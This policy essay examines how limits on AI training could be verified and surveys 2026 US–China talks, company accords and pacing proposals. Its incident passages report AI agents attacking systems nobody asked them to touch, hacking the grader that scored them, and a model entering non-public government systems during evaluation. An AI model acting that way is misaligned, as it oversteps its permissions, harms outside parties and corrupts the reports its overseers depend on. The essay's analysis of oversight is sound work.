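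Writing on AI verification has grown quickly since Baker's study. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) catalogues measures for tasks such as locating chips and ruling out large training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews and spying. If the layers are independent, a cheat has to defeat all of them. All these checks depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are.

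### Finding the buildings

Satellites can find large data centres because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts, almost all of which turns into heat. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, explain that removing that much heat takes cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

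Koopmanschap and Barten cite one test in which a program searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. This is a single study with very few small sites, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But the test assumed that nobody was hiding anything. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that tried hard might conceal 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

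Electricity records are of limited help. Data centres draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A 100-kilowatt data centre would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary businesses.

Supporters of Plan A are optimistic about finding the sites because most of the world's AI computing is concentrated. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise an interview in which Kokotajlo argues that about 99 per cent of it sits in large data centres that governments could declare. If that is right, a secret project would have little computing power compared with the rest of the world, though it might not need much.

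### How many chips reach the limit?

An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second at its peak. Scher and colleagues assume a developer gets half that in practice, or about 10^15. One chip would therefore take 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 operations. Sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take two years. That is why the draft lets people keep up to 16 without registering them.

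Newer chips shorten these times. Nvidia sells its GB200 chips in racks of 72, and one rack has roughly the computing power of 180 H100s. A single rack could reach 10^24 operations in about 65 days.

Other draft agreements set higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list one at 10^25 operations and two at 10^27. The table applies Scher and colleagues' assumptions to all three levels.

| H100s, or equivalent | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^27 | Can satellites find the site? |
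|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years | No |
| 100 | 117 days | 3.2 years | 320 years | No |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years | Doubtful |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3.2 years | Usually, if nobody hides it |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 117 days | Yes, unless the state hides it very well |

Someone with a shipping container of chips could therefore exceed the MIRI limit in four months without being detected by satellite. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, anyone with fewer than 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to exceed it. A treaty with the higher limit could rely largely on finding buildings, but the MIRI draft would have to rely on knowing where the chips are.

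The lower limit still gives the other parties a margin for error. Scher and colleagues set it below the level they consider dangerous, so a cheat with one container would end up with a model weaker than many that already exist. To build a more capable model than today's best, the cheat would need far more chips or much better methods. The margin will therefore last only as long as methods do not improve much.

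### Counting the chips

New chips are the easiest part of the system to watch. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, three companies make the special memory they need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory through packaging and transport to a registered site. If they lost track of chips, governments could stop production at the handful of plants that make them. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants hoped for similar control over uranium mines, though there were many more mines than there are chip plants.

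Existing chips are harder to trace. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It had matched only 15 per cent to particular buildings, but it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could trace much of the rest, which would leave perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China alone.

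These numbers leave room for a secret project, because ten thousand chips are only 0.05 per cent of the total and could pass the draft's limit in little more than a day. Governments already have the sales records and customs powers to begin a count. They still need a shared register and a way to check whether chips reported as broken or destroyed really are. The longer they wait, the harder the count will be, because any chips sold without a record may have to be found later.

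### Checking what the chips did

Once inspectors know where a chip is, they have to find out whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The owner will not want to show them the model, the data or the code. Checking what a chip is doing is the least developed part of verification, and most research since 2025 has concentrated on it.

One way to check compliance is to use secure chips that keep a sealed log of their work, which an inspector could later compare with what the owner had declared. Many chips already have some security features, such as ones that let them start up only with approved software. But a government that owns the chips could probably defeat these features, and it might not trust a foreign manufacturer's design. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate of two to five years to develop features that could withstand tampering by a capable state.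 Companies would then have to make new chips or refit old ones.

Checks from outside the chip could come sooner because they would work with existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that sits on the cables into a data centre and makes a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all the traffic. The fingerprint does not reveal the data. If inspectors become suspicious, the owner has to show that the work it declared would have produced exactly that traffic. The device does not show whether the declared work was allowed, and it does not help inspectors find other data centres.

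Power use is another clue to what a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements from an Nvidia H200 to test whether the current flowing into a chip can confirm its owner's account of the workload. It would be much harder to monitor a building full of chips whose owner is trying to disguise the signal.

Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check whether the results match. Or they could connect the chips with slow cables, which would prevent training but still allow finished models to run, because training needs chips to exchange far more data. This applied to the methods of 2025, but slow cables would become a less effective limit if better ways of training over them were developed.

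Baker and colleagues find a plausible answer to every technical problem they identify, but warn that cheats could probably get round the technical layers until researchers have made much more progress. A treaty that came into force in 2026 would have to use cruder methods. Inspectors would live at the data centres, as Americans once lived outside the missile plant at Votkinsk, and operators would switch off any chips that the inspectors could not check. Governments could do this now, but it would cost the owners much more.

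### Asking people and spying

Whistleblowers could report treaty violations without any new technology. A secret project would employ engineers, technicians and builders, and some of them might think it was dangerous. Scher points to an American programme that gives people who report financial fraud 10 to 30 per cent of the money that regulators collect, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For an AI treaty, asylum for whistleblowers and their families might matter more than money. Governments could set up such a scheme quickly, but it is hard to know whether anyone on a small, loyal team in a country that punishes dissent would come forward.

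Interviews have a similar weakness. Inspectors can look for contradictions between the accounts of people who worked together, and the Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to question staff. Lie detectors would add little, since scientists have not shown that they are reliable for screening. The number of people to interview is at least manageable, since Scher puts those who matter to frontier research in the thousands or tens of thousands.

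The United States and China would each trust their own spying more than any other layer of verification, because they control it themselves. Spying can also begin before there is a treaty. But its evidence is hard to share without exposing the source, so a government that made an accusation might have to ask the world to take its word, as the United States did over China's alleged nuclear test at Lop Nur.

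These methods matter most for the ban on research, because experiments can be very small. According to a study that Scher cites, developers needed less computing power than eight H100s provide to work out about half of the innovations behind two leading models. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But ideas that work on a small scale often fail on a large one, so researchers need many more chips to find out which ones are useful, which makes the researchers easier to catch. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

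### Better methods and faster chips

A treaty that limited only chips would gradually stop working, even if everybody obeyed it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over six years, and the container in the worked example could then train it in four months. Technical checks alone cannot solve this problem, so the draft has to restrict research as well.

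Research bans slow this decline but probably cannot stop it, because every small improvement by a hidden group lowers the number of chips the next group needs. A sudden advance would be worse, because governments might learn of it only after someone had used it. The technical body could lower the limits in response, but inspectors would then have to find still smaller clusters, and the limit in the MIRI draft is already close to the smallest size they can detect.

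Chips also accumulate during a pause. In Gan's model, a follower is six months behind a leader. The follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it learns much from the leader and has less to copy as the gap closes. But if both keep adding computers during the pause, then the longer the pause lasts, the faster a side that cheats can move. After two years, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up, which leaves the other side less time to notice and respond.

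In Gan's example, the pause can hold as long as enough monitoring to deter cheating costs less than each country gains from cooperating. That stops being true after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the period to 31.8 months, and doubling it means no agreement is worth making. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the dates aren't suitable for planning. The direction of the effect still matters because Plan A's pause would last 60 months. An obvious remedy is to limit the growth in computing power too, and the MIRI draft would let its council cap chip production.

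### Models that already exist

Hardware limits do little to control a model once it has been trained, because it is easy to copy and takes far fewer chips to run than to train. The draft is therefore meant to stop training before anyone produces a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues say that if one already existed, governments would have to control how people used AI as well as how they trained it, which would be much more intrusive.

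When they wrote, they did not think it obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence. That view is now harder to defend because AI does crucial engineering work on its successors. A hidden team of AI researchers could eventually consist mostly of copies of a model running on ordinary-looking computers, with no salaries, no building full of staff and nobody to blow the whistle. This is the strongest objection to a treaty that relies on hardware, and it gets stronger the longer governments wait.

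### Secrets

Inspectors might steal valuable models or learn where a country's military computers are. Fear of exposing military sites helped to defeat the 1946 plan, and the 2025 air strikes on inspected plants in Iran will not have reduced that fear. But large data centres are already visible from space, so a register of them would reveal less than inspections would have revealed about Stalin's Soviet Union.

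Industrial secrets are easier to protect. Baker quotes the IAEA as saying that nobody has substantiated an improper disclosure of the information its inspectors have collected since 1970. The MIRI draft would forbid inspectors to take away data or storage devices and would allow them less physical access to the most sensitive sites. That last concession might be necessary to win over armies and intelligence agencies, but it would also make those sites the best place for a state to hide a forbidden project.

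### Force and the abuse of power

Under the MIRI draft, any party with credible evidence that someone is about to build superintelligence could seize chips, sabotage the project or bomb the data centre. The other parties would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. Scher and colleagues prefer to state this openly because they think parties are less likely to cheat if they know what will happen.

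Allowing countries to enforce the treaty by attack has the same defects as deterrence by sabotage, although the draft at least adds an agreed limit and a procedure for settling doubts first. A treaty clause would hardly persuade Washington to accept a Chinese strike on Texas. It might also make a government that had misread the evidence more willing to attack, because it could tell itself that the attack was legal.

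Kokotajlo's group suggests a less violent method. The United States and China could each hold switches that disable the other's new AI chips, or build their data centres in third countries, where they would be easier to destroy without starting a war. Scher and colleagues mention similar options but leave them out of their treaty text. A switch would make the threat easier to carry out, but hackers would try to seize it, and each government would worry that its rival might use it in an unrelated dispute.

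Verification could also give governments too much power over their own citizens by showing them who owned chips, what researchers worked on and which models people trained. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence, which would be a far greater concentration of power. Baker and colleagues suggest protections such as checking only projects that use thousands of chips and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. A treaty that applies from 16 chips upward could not use the first protection.

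Other countries would have good reason to worry about the United States and China, which would run the system. The two governments could amend the MIRI treaty by themselves, and the amendments would bind everyone. Other members could recommend changes, but the council would not have to adopt them. The NPT also treats its members unequally, but it does not let two of them rewrite the terms for the rest. A country that refused to join would lose access to new AI chips, and if it built its own chips, the treaty would permit an attack on them.

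## Does a day-after framework for AI exist in December 2026?

No day-after framework for AI exists in December 2026. The United States and China have agreed to talk about advanced AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they have not limited what either may build or settled what happens if one builds superintelligence. Other governments have produced a human rights convention, a scientific panel and a series of summits. The most specific ideas about limits come from two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, which have only just begun to discuss how to measure them.

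### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their summaries of the meeting. A government that let a machine decide on a nuclear strike would be breaking its word, whereas most official statements about AI rule nothing out.

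The promise required little of either government, since neither had shown any wish for such a machine. It had no verification measures, and these would be hard to add because satellites cannot show how the software in a command centre works. A president could also keep formal control while relying almost entirely on an AI system's warning of incoming missiles. The commitment has not grown stronger since, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference of May 2026 dropped a reference to human control from its draft text.

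### An alert channel without a threshold

In the summer of 2026, accidents gave governments something more immediate to discuss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes the one that worried him most, the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident. (Hugging Face hosts AI models online.) A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work.

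The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could cause a catastrophe. He thinks that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. He runs a competitor of OpenAI, but he does not treat the incident as one company's failure. He says similar, less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

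On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), he kept chip export controls out of the proposal. Trump and Xi agreed to the idea later that week, during Xi's state visit to Washington.

Each government published its own text. The American one is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). In the passage quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November 2026, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". The Chinese text, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026),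 is almost identical but calls the subject AI. The difference in terms hardly matters for a conversation but would matter a great deal for a treaty, since a limit on "super intelligence" in the American sense would apply to every chatbot.

The two governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". China's public summary did not list these subjects. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, spoke of jointly preventing the misuse of AI, according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). *Xi-Trump Talks* (Pandey, 2026) paraphrases Xi as telling Trump that the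 two countries should use each other's strengths in AI "instead of guarding against each other". This was probably partly a complaint about the chip controls that Bessent had kept out of the talks.

*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that neither government has promised to slow AI development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that nobody has publicly said who will staff the alert channel, which incidents the two sides must report, or what the government that receives a warning should do. Christopher LaRoche, a specialist in nuclear policy, worries that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

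A recent case shows why the reporting threshold matters. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had seen any patient's records. Washington might consider this too minor to report, while Beijing might want to know about any model that breaks into a foreign government's computers. Australia, the country affected, is not part of the arrangement.

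By 17 November, the two governments had not announced a date for the exchange due that month. Neither Chinese state media nor Bessent mentioned a session of the dialogue in their accounts of the summit that followed.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure it always remains under human control. The account reports nothing that Trump said about AI. The two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI.

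Trump went further, saying that he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent was more specific in a television interview the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip.

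Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Bessent's wording also varied, from "any" military decision to "major military actions" and finally to launching a "major military operation". A drone choosing a single target would be covered by the first version but might not be by the last. It is also unclear whether a human is "involved" if an officer approves a list of a hundred targets in a minute. To produce a written text, the two governments would have had to settle such questions, or at least notice that they disagreed.

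On the day of the Shenzhen talks, Trump also told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for cooperation.

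The two countries' positions do differ, but each also suits the country's place in the race. The leader has less reason to accept rules, while a country short of advanced chips gains from a friendlier relationship and loses less from restraint. Xi has not proposed a limit on Chinese AI either. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that chips and export controls remained in dispute after the meeting.

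### Conventions, panels and summits

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has drawn up the first legally binding international treaty on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. Countries that join must ensure that AI use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether to ban particular uses. The treaty needs five ratifications to come into force, including at least three from Council members.

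Even with many more ratifications, the convention would not be a day-after framework. It does not apply to national defence, and countries need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. A government would probably describe a race to superintelligence as such an activity. The United States signed the convention under Biden, but signing alone does not bind a country. China took no part in drafting it.

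In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, whose first meetings were planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel is to summarise research on the risks and benefits of AI without recommending policies, and neither body deals with military AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members.

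The UN panel could still be useful, because a consensus on how to recognise dangerous abilities in a model would make it easier to agree on a trigger. The 1958 conference on detecting nuclear tests helped the test-ban negotiators in a similar way, but its experts were answering a question from the nuclear powers. No government has asked the panel how to verify a limit on AI.

The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. Later summits gave more attention to investment and wider access to AI. The United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 produced another voluntary declaration.

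The most concrete result came from Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese developer Zhipu, promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. No government has accepted such a rule about when to stop for itself. But each company chooses its own threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it, and there is no penalty for changing the threshold later. Companies can easily revise such promises, as Anthropic did when it dropped its commitment to pause.

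### Self-policing in Washington

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, during both training and use, and ensures that they do not hack into other systems.
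2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. If they keep to the Accord, outsiders will learn of some problems that a company might otherwise have hidden or missed. But the Accord does not limit how capable a model may be, and an auditor who found that a company's controls had failed could not stop the company from training its next model.

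Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal duties. The signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to turn its measures into law. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) describes it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". Amodei signed but called it only "a start". On the same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The Accord's second and fourth layers should prevent this sort of failure, but the episode is a reason to doubt that a company's own staff and board will always do so.

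Some laws do bind the companies. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will impose similar duties from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but does not forbid training them. Companies that break these laws can face fines, which no international arrangement on AI provides for. None of the laws requires a developer to stop at a particular level of ability.

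### Two companies discuss a limit

Amodei had thought that calls in 2023 to pause AI made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By the time of his September 2026 essay, he was convinced that companies must slow down. He cited the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and the much faster progress of AI since the summer, which he attributed to AI increasingly helping to build its own successors. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached a critical level could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

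Amodei proposed three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access that employees have, so they could examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Banks already work with resident supervisors in this way. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. He warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

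Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and has since begun working with such evaluators. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. Four of them cover risk assessments, testing and audits, resident evaluators, and slower progress at the frontier. The other is a speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI would build better AI with little human help. It comes closest to a plan for the arrival of superintelligence.

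Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to seek an understanding with China while keeping its export controls, and to slow down without losing its lead. Beijing would find this hard to accept because, like the Soviet Union in 1946, it would have to agree to rules that left its rival permanently ahead. China might still value a lower risk of catastrophe, but the plan offers it little else.

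On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they would measure progress by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

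Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Suppose the three words that actually followed had probabilities of 1/8, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse, 4, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. These tests take little compute and give an exact number, and models that predict text better have generally also been more capable.

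Anthropic replied within four days with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), in which Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders, published its perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. He also argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. They would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error at tasks such as programming. A model can become much better at hacking this way without getting any better at predicting the next word.

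Kaplan's objection is serious because a limit that leaves out the most dangerous abilities could make companies feel safer than they are. But companies could still set a useful limit by combining perplexity with tests of particular skills. The two companies have at least started to argue publicly about the right problem, which is what should trigger the rules. Neither has offered a way to check the other's figures, and Chinese developers are not part of the discussion.

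### Rehearsing the arrival

RAND has run "day after" exercises since the early 1990s, at first about nuclear crises. Players work through a crisis and its aftermath, then return to the present and ask what governments should have done beforehand. In 2025 RAND applied the method to advanced AI in a series called *Infinite Potential*. In one scenario, players acting as the American president's security advisers have to respond to a large cyberattack without knowing that it comes from AI agents nobody controls.

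The exercise suggests a good use for the alert channel with China. Advisers who cannot tell a runaway model from a Chinese attack might recommend retaliating against China, and a prompt call from Beijing could make them hesitate. But they would have to believe the caller, and a government that had launched the attack would also blame a runaway model. The exercises have produced reports and advice, but no government has turned them into rules.

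In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke at a World Economic Forum session in Davos titled "The Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They discussed how soon AGI might arrive and what it would do to jobs, and both said they would prefer slower progress. Amodei argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he and Hassabis could settle the pace between them. The session produced no agreement. Oppenheimer's "day after" was a deadline that governments had missed, whereas the Davos speakers mostly imagined life after AGI.

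### Is this 1963 again?

People compared the alert channel to the nuclear hotline as soon as the governments announced it. The comparison is encouraging because the hotline limited no weapons either, yet the Partial Test Ban Treaty followed within two months. Rivals with no reliable way to explain an accident to each other are unlikely to agree on anything harder. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. The September summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) valued the working groups it set up because they could keep disputes from escalating.

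The timing is also better than it was for the bomb. The superpowers set up the hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis, whereas the United States and China have begun talking before anyone has built superintelligence and before AI has caused a crisis on that scale. Their armed forces also plan a memorandum on crisis communication. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If their experts exchange testing methods, they might agree on which results are alarming, and any future limit would depend on that agreement.

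However, the test ban followed the hotline so quickly because governments had already been negotiating it for eight years. The United States and China are not negotiating a limit on AI, so a good summit would have no partly negotiated agreement to complete. Trump opposes robust regulation, and after Shenzhen, Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American companies to keep their lead.

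Chips are another obstacle. Most draft treaties depend on counting them, but Bessent left chip controls out of the alert proposal, and the Commerce Department tightened those controls three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen. The two governments would have to discuss chips before they could verify a limit on AI.

The record of earlier contacts is poor too. American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it did not lead to regular meetings. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary, which shows that a channel is no help when one side refuses to use it.

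For now, the stronger case is that no day-after framework exists. Like the hotline, the alert channel may well reduce the danger of accidental war, but it gives little reason to expect a treaty soon. A written definition of the incidents that each side must report would be better evidence of an early-stage framework, and so would talks that include chips.

### Against the five tests

The table applies the five tests to each arrangement or proposal. "Proposed" means that somebody has suggested a measure but the parties it would bind have not adopted it. Even together, the partial passes do not make a framework. The laws have penalties and the Accord provides for outside auditors, but neither applies to a Chinese government project. The arrangements that include China have no way to check anything.

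| Arrangement | Written limit | Binds the states able to build it | Checks | Consequences | Plan for the arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons, 2024 | Partly: humans must decide on their use | Politically, not legally | No | No | No |
| US–China dialogue and alert channel, September 2026 | No | Both take part, but promised only to talk and give warnings | No | No | Partly: warnings, with no agreed threshold |
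| Understanding on military AI, November 2026 | No: nothing in writing | Only by the American account | No | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Duties on how people use AI, with no cap on capability | No | Partly: members report on themselves | No set penalties | No |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | No | No | No | No | No |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Partly: each company sets its own | No | Partly: companies publish their policies | No | Partly: stop if risks pass the company's threshold |
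| White House Accord, September 2026 | No cap on capability | No: six American companies | Partly: outside auditors | No | No |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Proposed | Proposed | Partly: resident evaluators at Anthropic, proposed elsewhere | Not settled | Proposed: a speed limit on self-improvement |
| OpenAI's capability limits | Proposed | No: companies only | No agreed method | No | Proposed: safeguards before each new level |
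| American state laws and the EU's AI Act | No cap on capability | No: only companies within their reach | Partly: reports, and some audits | Yes: fines | No |
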